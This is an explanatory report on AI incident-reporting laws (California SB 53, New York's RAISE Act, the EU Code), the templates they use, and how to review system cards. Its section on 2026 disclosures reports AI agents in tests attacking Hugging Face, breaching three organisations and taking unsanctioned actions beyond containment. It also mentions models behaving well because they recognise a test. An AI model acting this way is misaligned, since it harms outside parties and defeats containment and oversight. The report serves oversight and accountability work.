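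SB 53's whistleblower rules define "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting rules do. Under the whistleblower definition, the theft of model weights counts even if it causes only property damage. An employee could therefore correctly call an event a critical safety incident even though the company has no duty to report it.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, aligns some key definitions with California's, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The wording on loss of control and deception in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* matches California's. The reporting rules in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) differ from California's mainly in the deadline.

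| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report due | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline starts when the developer | becomes aware of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did |
| Imminent danger to life or of serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
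| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Required content | Nine items, seven of them in the first report | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
| Later reports | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional amendment | Optional amendment |
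| Publicity | No publication required | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary |

For a frontier model, the deadline in California's SB 53 matches the EU's only for the last group of harms in the Code. Some summaries reduce the European deadlines to a single figure. The law firm Freshfields describes the timing in California and the EU as similar, but it compares SB 53 with the EU AI Act's separate 15-day rule for high-risk AI systems.

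The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of days allowed. In Europe and New York, a reasonable suspicion or belief is enough, so a developer can't wait until it is certain. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a developer could argue that it was still investigating. New York's statute joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one applies, which leaves some doubt about when the deadline starts.

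According to IRMI, a large developer that fails to report faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation in both California and New York, but New York's maximum rises to $3 million for each later violation.

### The Commission's template for serious incidents

The Commission published its incident-reporting template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information required by Commitment 9 of the Code. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the template comes in PDF and Word formats and that the Commission expects it to make reports more consistent.

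| Field | What the developer enters | What to watch for when comparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Dates | The start and end of the incident, or best estimates | These dates don't show when the developer found out |
| 2. Harm | The harm, and the person or group affected | One incident can affect many people or organisations |
| 3. Events | What led to the incident, directly or indirectly | The account may start before the model was involved |
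| 4. Model | The model involved | One name can cover several versions with different safeguards |
| 5. Evidence | A description of the material on the model's involvement | A description is weaker evidence than the material itself |
| 6. Response | What the developer has done or intends to do, if anything | Plans and finished work can appear together |
| 7. Recommendation | What the authorities should do, if anything | The developer may recommend nothing |
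| 8. Root cause | The model's inputs and outputs, contributing factors and any safeguards that failed | This can arrive long after the first report |
| 9. Patterns | Related findings from monitoring, such as near misses | Developers that monitor more will find more |

The developer fills in the first seven fields for the initial report and notes any information it doesn't yet have. The level of detail depends on the incident's severity, so a short report isn't necessarily incomplete. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The deadline for the final report therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer finishes that work.

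In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal points out that the reporting template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though developers report in stages. The firm also notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

The nine items also omit the date the developer became aware of its model's involvement, which is when the deadline starts. The four items required in California and New York include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. An official who received only the required information couldn't tell whether the report was on time. Agencies can ask for more, and a developer that wants to show it met the deadline should include the date of discovery anyway.

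The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a separate draft template, is a better model. It has separate fields for the type of report, the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, the date the manufacturer realised the incident was reportable, and the date of the report. The two templates serve different duties, and the European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance for high-risk systems doesn't cover the duty on general-purpose models.

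### A procedure for comparing notices

A reviewer can compare public notices by recording the same nine facts about each one, beginning with the dates:

1. **Event:** when the incident started and ended.
2. **Discovery:** when the developer first noticed the incident, and when it linked the incident to its model. These can be different days.
3. **Notice to the affected party:** when the developer told the people or organisation harmed. If they found out first, record that date too.
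4. **Notice to government:** when the developer told an authority, and which one.
5. **Publication:** when the first public statement appeared, and when the full account did.
6. **Harm:** who was affected, and how.
7. **Model:** the exact version, and whether its safeguards were on.
8. **Response:** which fixes are finished and which are planned.
9. **Verification:** who outside the developer checked the account, and what they could see.

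Missing dates should stay blank until the reviewer has checked the notice itself. News articles often give only the publication date, which is easy to copy into the wrong row.

### The 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Three sets of incidents in mid-2026 show how much notices can differ. All of them happened during tests in which AI agents acted against real organisations or people outside the test.

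OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published separate reports the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations, which Anadolu Agency covered in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported on its own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Wright (2026) summarises that report in *AI Round-Up*.

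In the table, "to check" marks a fact that a reviewer should look up in the original notice.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 11–13 July | Tests dating back to April | Tests on 25–28 July |
| Discovery | 20 July | To check | To check |
| Affected party | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July | To check | To check |
| Notice to government | To check | To check | The institute is itself a government body |
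| Publication | Full report on 26 August | 30 July | 4 August |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face | Three organisations | An open-source project was the main target |
| Models | OpenAI agents; version to check | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response | OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July | To check | Contained within about an hour |
| Outside check | METR and Redwood Research | To check | To check |

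The institute published its report seven days after its last day of testing, while OpenAI's full report came 44 days after the attack ended. But OpenAI needed the first seven of those days to identify its agents as the likely attackers, and it published jointly with two outside groups. A quick notice and a full investigation serve different purposes, so it would be fairer to compare first statements separately from full reports.

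Anthropic disclosed the breaches between 91 and 120 days after the earliest of its misconfigured tests, depending on when in April that test took place. This is the longest interval of the three, but a reviewer would need the discovery date to tell how long Anthropic knew about the breaches before disclosing them.

The Hugging Face case also shows why laws start the deadline when a developer becomes aware of an incident. A five-day deadline running from the end of the attack would have expired on 18 July, two days before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. But starting from awareness gives a developer with poor monitoring more time, so a reviewer should look at the delay before discovery as well as the delay after it.

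OpenAI's account has the clearest outside check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The UK institute is independent of the companies whose models it tested, but it was reporting a containment failure in its own tests, so an outside check of its account would also be useful.

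The institute's notice is the most useful for estimating how often something goes wrong because it includes the number of tests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but comparing how often each model acted this way also requires the number of runs per model. The institute had also turned off Sol's filters for detecting and blocking cyber activity, so Sol's result doesn't apply to the product that customers use.

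Anyone extending the table to Meta and Google should give each incident its own column. If reviewers find no notice, they should record that but not assume the company had no incidents.

### The Australian Medicare case

An incident involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, occurred on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Because the exact day in August isn't given, the delay after OpenAI found out could be anywhere from 10 to 40 days.

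The next table applies four deadlines from the laws above to these dates. The comparison is only arithmetic, since those laws may not have covered the incident or a notice to the Australian government.

| Deadline | Counted from the event | Counted from discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | Missed; ended 21 June | Missed |
| 5 days | Missed; ended 23 June | Missed |
| 10 days | Missed; ended 28 June | Met only if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
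| 15 days | Missed; ended 3 July | Met only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |

With a 15-day deadline, the same notice is either 69 days late or possibly on time. The exact discovery date would settle this if the deadline runs from discovery. If it runs from the later point when the developer links the incident to its model or decides that the incident qualifies, the notice could have met even a 72-hour deadline. For example, a developer that learned of an event in August and established its model's involvement on 8 September would have until 11 September.

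The 84-day figure is accurate, but OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first 44 to 74 of those days, so calling the whole period its reporting delay would be misleading. A reviewer should report both intervals, because the time before OpenAI knew concerns detection, and the remaining 10 to 40 days concern what it did with the information.

Medicare is a government scheme, so the notice of 10 September may count as notice to both the government and the affected party. If so, the same date belongs in both rows. Any patients whose information was affected would still need a separate entry, because a notice to the government does not inform them.

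### What the notices can and can't measure

A reviewer can use public notices to count how many documents each developer published and how many gave a discovery date, and to measure how long each step took. The unit of counting needs to be clear, because the UK institute's report could count as one notice, 10 runs or 19 actions. The Hugging Face attack was one incident, but it led to at least four public accounts, from Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research.

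Later disclosures change the number of known incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A search for documents titled "incident report" would miss incidents that developers describe only in system cards.

Readers can't tell from these counts which developer has the safest models. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and one that publishes freely will look worse than one that doesn't publish. Some incidents become public because the victim announced them, so companies whose models affect well-known organisations may also appear more often. A reviewer also can't turn the counts into rates without the number of tests or the amount of use.

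Confidential notices could fill part of this gap, but official figures are still scarce. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. The state's register of agency reports lists Cal OES's first annual summary, under the title *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, as due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the register listed no earlier filing.

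New York's first summary is due a year later, on 1 January 2028. Commitment 9 of the EU Code sets no date for the AI Office to publish totals. Neither the California office nor the AI Office appears to have published a count yet. According to Wright, the AI Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August how they respond when models breach containment. Those requests don't show how many serious incidents the companies had reported.

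California's summary will cover incidents that the office has reviewed, so its total may differ from the number reported. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. It will anonymise and combine the information, so readers probably won't be able to compare companies or match an entry to a public notice. The total could also be low because the law defines incidents narrowly, and many of those that made news in 2026 may not qualify.

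A future federal rule could make the state totals harder to compare. Both states can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule. New York requires developers that do this to send its office copies of their federal incident reports. California's SB 53 does not, so an incident reported under the federal rule could appear in New York's summary but not California's.

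## Estimating reading time and choosing what to read closely

Campsie and colleagues collected 476,000 words of safety documents. One person would need about 33 hours to read them once at an average speed, or about 79 hours at a speed suited to very difficult text. Checking the evidence takes longer. Few reviewers have that much time for each round of releases, so they need to estimate the work in advance and choose which parts to read closely.

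### The formula and the reading speeds

The calculation is simple:

hours = words ÷ (words per minute × 60) × readings × reviewers

| Reading speed | Whole collection, 476,000 words | GPT-6 Astra card, 28,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 words a minute | 26 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 238 words a minute | 33 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 175 words a minute | 45 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 100 words a minute | 79 hours | 4.7 hours |

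The formula gives total staff time. If two people each read the whole collection twice at 100 words a minute, they need 317 hours between them, or about eight working weeks. If they divide the documents instead, each document has one reader, so the last factor is 1.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, and most read between 175 and 300. People who read English as a second language are slower, so reading may take longer in an office in Brussels.

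The figure of 100 words a minute has weaker support. It is a rule of thumb for very challenging material, taken from Boise State University's *Calculating the Total Estimated Reading Time*, a guide for lecturers. Brysbaert found a difference in speed between reading a text and scanning it, but no evidence for the separate speeds that some older research assigned to purposes such as learning a text (200 words a minute) and memorising it (138). The estimate of 79 hours is therefore best treated as a cautious planning figure.

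When only a document's page count is known, Boise State University suggests estimating the words per page by counting the lines on a typical page and the words in five of those lines. Readers can leave out pages that contain only charts. Assuming an average of 250 words per page, Anthropic's 212-page card for Claude Fable 5.1 has about 53,000 words, which would take 3.7 hours to read at the average speed and 8.8 hours at the slow one.

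### Why checking takes longer than reading

These speeds apply to people who only need to understand a text. Minnesota State's *Course Load Estimation* distinguishes this from "engaging" with a text, which includes working on problems and drawing inferences while reading. A reviewer engages with a text in this way and also has to stop to look things up.

Old reading tests give a rough idea of how much difficult material slows readers. In the tests Brysbaert describes, students read short paragraphs and marked a word that didn't fit. They read about 309 words a minute when the paragraphs were easy. On a test with college-level paragraphs, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The college-level test also lasted longer, and its wrong words may have been harder to spot, so the difficulty of the text may not explain the whole difference. Neither test required students to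 open another document.

Checking time depends more on the number of claims than on the number of words. A reviewer can read Anthropic's sentence about outside testing of Opus 5.5 in a few seconds, but has to open METR's summary to learn that the test had only five tasks. It therefore makes sense to add a second term:

total hours = reading hours + claims × minutes per claim ÷ 60

Checking thirty claims at 20 minutes each would add ten hours. Those numbers are invented, and a reviewer can replace them by timing the first few checks. Boise State University's worked example uses a simpler allowance, adding 25 minutes for note-taking and other activities to 50 minutes of reading. The same proportion would raise 33 hours of reading to 50 hours in total, and 79 hours to 119.

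### How many people regulators have

The AI Office has a safety unit for the most advanced models, but reports of its size differ. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put it at 36 people in July 2026. A few days later, the Greek business site ot.gr, citing Politico, gave 37 and added that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a parliamentary reply from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that puts the unit at over 40, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures may reflect different dates or different ways of counting contractors.

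The unit is also growing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people in total, and that the Commission expects about 40 more positions across the two in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion of 38 people. That figure is close to both the unit's current size and the number of planned posts, so adding it to either without checking what it covers could count the same posts twice.

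A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The experts aren't full-time staff of the unit, so adding 60 to its headcount would be misleading.

California's Department of Justice enforces SB 53 and shares the work with Cal OES and the Department of Technology. According to a 2025 California Legislature analysis, the Justice Department expected to need eight positions, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, at about $2 million a year. This estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final law assigns to Cal OES, so the department may need fewer people than it expected. GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* later reported that the department was asking for $4.3 million,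 with consultants costing about $250,000 a year.

| Body | Known capacity | Figure with no public source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office safety unit | 36 to just over 40 people | How many review Model Reports, and how long the reports are |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts | Hours each expert works for the panel |
| California Department of Justice | Eight positions expected | How many it has filled for SB 53 |
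| Cal OES | 1,914 positions for all its work in 2026–27 | How many work on SB 53 |
| California Department of Technology | None given | How many work on SB 53 |

The Cal OES total comes from a California Senate budget document and covers everything from disaster response to grants, so it doesn't show how many people read AI safety documents.

If 37 people divided the 476,000 words among themselves, each would need about two hours at the slow speed. The safety unit therefore has enough people to read the public documents once. Matching documents to expertise is harder. A unit with many cybersecurity specialists and two biologists would still depend on those two for every developer's biology results. The unit also has to read the confidential Model Reports, and its members have other duties, such as following up incidents.

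Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not appear to match its tasks, according to The Next Web. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which is more than twice the 71 now in the two units.

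More readers would solve only part of the problem. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other groups argue that the most demanding EU obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. Regulators need access to the models to do this, but The Next Web reports that the AI Office struggled to get access to some, including Anthropic's Mythos.

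### Separating new text from repeated text

Developers reuse text from one card to the next, so a reviewer who knows the previous card can save time by comparing the two:

1. Extract the text of both cards, and remove contents pages, page numbers and PDF bookmarks.
2. Split the text into paragraphs and use comparison software to match them, including paragraphs that have moved.
3. Label each paragraph as identical, edited, new or deleted.
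4. Divide the number of words in identical paragraphs by the total in the new card. This gives the share carried over.
5. Read every edit, however small, and every deletion.

The fifth step matters because a one-word edit can change a conclusion. Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the Fable 5 summary from "low" to "very low", which could have left the rest of the sentence the same. Software that treats paragraphs as repeated when they are 95% alike would hide such a change. Deleted passages need a separate check because they don't appear in the new card.

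The share of repeated text also depends on which card's length it is divided by. If 100 pages of the 317-page Fable 5 card reappeared in the 212-page Fable 5.1 card, they would make up 47% of the new card but 32% of the old one. A reviewer planning how to read the new card needs the 47% figure.

No one appears to have published a figure for what share of a card's text a developer reuses from its previous card, and the available evidence is informal. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* skips the introduction to that model's card because it was "unchanged" as usual. But the introduction, contents and appendices together take up only 15 of the card's 194 pages, so skipping the introduction saves less than 8% of the reading. Readers could save more only by skipping repeated text in the chapters on tests and safeguards.

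If 40% of a 53,000-word card were repeated, a comparison could cut the reading time from 8.8 hours to 6.1. Reading the new 31,800 words at 100 words a minute takes 5.3 hours. Skimming the other 21,200 at 450 words a minute, a speed from the older research on reading, takes about 47 minutes.

A reviewer should also choose the earlier card carefully. Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 against Mythos 5.1, so the Fable 5.1 card is a better starting point for the risk chapters than the Opus 5 card. Repeated text can also be out of date. If a developer describes its safeguards in the same words for a much more capable model, the reviewer should ask whether the developer tested them again.

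### The dispute over length

Some readers who complain about long cards still want them. thezvi doubted that the tests in OpenAI's shorter GPT-5.5 card would detect new alignment problems. He would like every developer to run every test that any developer runs, which would make most cards longer.

OpenAI could have addressed two of his complaints with a few extra figures and a paragraph. It often compared GPT-5.5-Pro with the standard GPT-5.4 but left out GPT-5.4-Pro, so readers couldn't tell how much the Pro version had improved. It also didn't describe exactly what its prompt injection test measured.

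Detail also lets readers disagree with a developer. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as weaker in biology partly because the model wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. thezvi rejected that argument because he thought a competent user wouldn't let the model sit idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study, so the failures were little evidence of what such a user could achieve. He could make this objection only because the card described how the model had failed. Despite the card's length, he still complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their maximum scores and that the company was relying on impressions.

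Samadi doesn't think longer reports are the way to make a developer's reasoning easier to follow, writing that "length can create its own opacity". Meta's Muse Spark report is so comprehensive that readers may become confident before they understand the limits of its comparisons.

Both reviewers object to missing reasoning, and they differ mainly over how much additional material is worth having. Samadi counts 124 pages in the Claude 4 card, and rates it and the Muse Spark report as the strongest of the eight documents compared.

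A reviewer can test how easy a card is to review by choosing one important claim and counting the sections and documents needed to trace its evidence. A 200-page card that needs three clear references is easier to review than a 20-page card that depends on an unpublished report.

### What research on annual reports adds

Accounting researchers have thousands of company annual reports to compare, and they have studied the reports' length and repetition. *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) measured the length of US annual reports and the difficulty of their sentences and words. Companies with lower earnings published longer reports that were harder to read. Among profitable companies, those with easier reports had earnings that lasted longer.

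Difficult text could mean that managers are hiding bad news, or that bad news takes more explaining. The same doubt applies to system cards. A developer whose model behaved badly in testing may write more just because it has more to report.

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined US annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and more of the text carried over from the previous year. Almost all of the growth in length came from three of 150 topics: fair value, internal controls and risk factors. New accounting and securities rules explained most of that growth.

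The method applies to system cards better than the results do. Measuring repetition and identifying which subjects grew is useful, but legal requirements probably explain less of the growth in Anthropic's cards, because SB 53 doesn't require the largest addition, the capabilities chapter. There are also only a few dozen frontier system cards, with no common outcome measure comparable to earnings. Neither study observed people reading, so they can't show how much a reviewer would miss in a longer card.

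### Letting software extract the information

The *AI Transparency Atlas* is a useful example of automated review because Mamirov and colleagues describe each step:

1. The software takes a model and a subject from their scoring scheme, such as jailbreaks, and writes search queries.
2. A commercial search service returns passages from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources.
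3. Three language models read the passages separately and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
4. The majority label becomes the result for that subject.
5. The software applies the weights and adds up the model's score.

Three judges scored 50 models on 23 subjects for less than $3 in total, which is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 3,450 judgements. At this price, the judges probably read short extracts instead of whole cards.

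Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human readers. They ran the software on several kinds of model, which shows that it can process different documents but not that its labels are correct.

Voting removes some errors. If three judges each answered a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 3% of the time. But all three judges see the same search results. If the search misses a passage on page 140 of a system card, they may all answer "absent", and the unanimous vote will hide the error. With three possible labels, the judges can also give three different answers, and the method description doesn't specify how the software breaks that tie.

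Other errors to expect include:

- passages about a different version of the model
- a general statement labelled as "detailed" because it is long
- a correct passage missed because the developer uses another name for the subject
- high scores for well-documented tests that were badly designed

A reviewer considering such a system can measure its accuracy on a small sample. Two people label 50 items without seeing the software's answers, settle their disagreements, and compare their labels with the software's. If the software matches them on 45, its measured agreement is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. The sample should include plenty of "absent" labels, because those are most likely to lead to an unfair accusation.

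Software is safer for finding passages than for judging them. It can fill in the first draft of a content map, provided it gives a quotation and section number for each entry and a person checks the empty cells. Mamirov and colleagues plan to track changes between versions, so a later system might also help separate new text from old. They also recommend that developers publish their main facts in a machine-readable format, which would reduce search errors.

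### Regular reviews by outside groups

Outside groups could share the work by reviewing every major system card soon after its release. They would check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence and look for other explanations, such as a model behaving well because it recognised a test. They could also ask the designers of each test whether the developer had interpreted the results correctly, and keep a public list of suggested improvements for developers.

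The main reason to do this regularly is that developers will have stronger incentives to play down risks as models become more dangerous, because an alarming card could lead a government to intervene. Regular criticism discourages careless work. It could also help a developer's employees, who may sincerely believe a weak argument that nobody outside the company has examined.

The workload looks manageable for a small group. Reading a card like Fable 5.1's at the slow speed and checking 30 claims would take about 19 hours. Anthropic published five cards in under 17 weeks in 2026, so reviewing all of them at 19 hours each would take one person less than six hours a week. Covering several developers, with specialists for biology and cybersecurity, would require a team.

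Regular reviews could backfire if they mainly punished the developers that disclose the most, since a company that publishes no system card gives reviewers no weak tests to criticise. For each serious problem, reviewers should state whether competitors disclosed the same information, and treat a missing card as worse than a poor one. They would also need some confidential access, because they can't settle a dispute about private test results from a public card.

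### One day with one release

A reviewer with eight hours can follow this order, using the comparability checklist whenever a decision depends on a test score:

| Time | What to read | What to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | Release documents, dates and changelogs | Which versions applied on release day |
| 45 minutes | The card's summary and release judgement | Which few claims the release depends on |
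| 45 minutes | Threshold definitions in the safety framework | What result would have changed the decision |
| 2 hours | Tests closest to the most serious threshold | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
| 1 hour | Safeguards and remaining risk | What still protects people if the tests were wrong |
| 1 hour | Outside testers' own reports | What they tested, and who could edit their findings |
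| 1 hour | Comparison with the previous card | What the developer changed or deleted |
| 1 hour | The reviewer's notes and quotations | Which points need an answer from the developer |

The reviewer has two hours for threshold tests. If they spend half that time reading at 100 words a minute, they can cover about 6,000 words, or 24 pages at 250 words each. The scaling policy chapter in the Fable 5.1 card is 31 pages long, so the reviewer should start with the verdict closest to a threshold and leave tests with clear results until last.

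The reading order should depend on the developer's argument. If the developer agrees that its model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra and cybersecurity, another hour on safeguards will be more useful than a second hour on capability tests.

This plan puts rare, severe harms first, so a reader who follows it would miss most of what affects ordinary users. For example, it leaves no time for the results on conversations about self-harm, where thezvi notes that Opus 5 responded appropriately 69% of the time over several turns, compared with 58% for Fable 5. The reader would also miss most of the evidence on model welfare and bias, and gradual declines that show up only across several releases.

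Relevant evidence may also be in chapters that the plan omits. Anthropic said its new safety filters would interrupt users much less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. thezvi found support for this in the FrontierBench results, where the share of cases that triggered the filters fell from 42% to 5%. A reviewer who skipped the general performance results could easily miss that figure. A reviewer with a second day would do best to start with a random sample of the pages left unread on the first, because it could reveal problems they hadn't thought to look for.
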